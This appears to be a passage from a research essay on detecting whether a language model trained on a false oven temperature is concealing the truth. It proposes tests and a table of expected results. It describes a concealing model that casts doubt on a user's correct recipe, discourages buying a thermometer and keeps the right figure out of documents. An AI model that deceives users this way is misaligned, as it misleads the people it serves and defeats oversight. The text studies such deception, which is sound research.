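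A plain question may only trigger the trained answer, so the tester needs a neutral question that training is unlikely to have covered. The results from censored models suggest that the tester could ask the model to assess a recipe with no named author instead of its own advice. Hopkins and colleagues likewise found that models were better at spotting lies when asked whether "the AI" in a conversation had lied than when asked whether they themselves had. This may be because a model playing a role avoids breaking character.

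If a model has the goal of keeping a falsehood from being discovered, it should hide the truth in ways that nobody trained. It might discourage the user from buying an oven thermometer, or keep the correct figure out of a document that the user will read. A trained denial is much weaker evidence of such a goal. For example, the models in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) learned to use a fact, such as a secret word, while denying that they knew it. Their developers trained them to do both, so the denials don't show that the models had a goal of their own.

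The table gives the expected result of each test. It includes a *contrary model*, which learned to avoid the truth after being trained on scattered wrong answers.

| Test | Document-trained model | Disbelieving model | Contrary model | Concealing model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user already has a reliable recipe that says 350°F | Disagrees with the recipe or changes its mind | Still says 450°F | Still gives a wrong figure | Casts doubt on the recipe, or gives up if the user won't be fooled |
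| The dial reads 100 degrees too high | 550°F | 450°F | Anything except 450°F | 550°F |
| Assess an unsigned recipe that says 450°F | Approves it | Rejects it | Knows that it is wrong but may approve it | Approves it if rejecting it would expose the falsehood |
| Untrained efforts to hide the correct figure | None | None | None needed | Likely |

These tests can also check the training-only view. A researcher could train pairs of models, one on false answers and the other with rewards for convincing users of the same falsehood, then keep only the pairs in which both models still used 350°F elsewhere. If the two models in a pair behaved alike on all four tests, they would differ in their training histories but not in their false statements. If only the rewarded model changed its answer to suit the listener, the two methods would have produced different behavior even though both models knew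 better.
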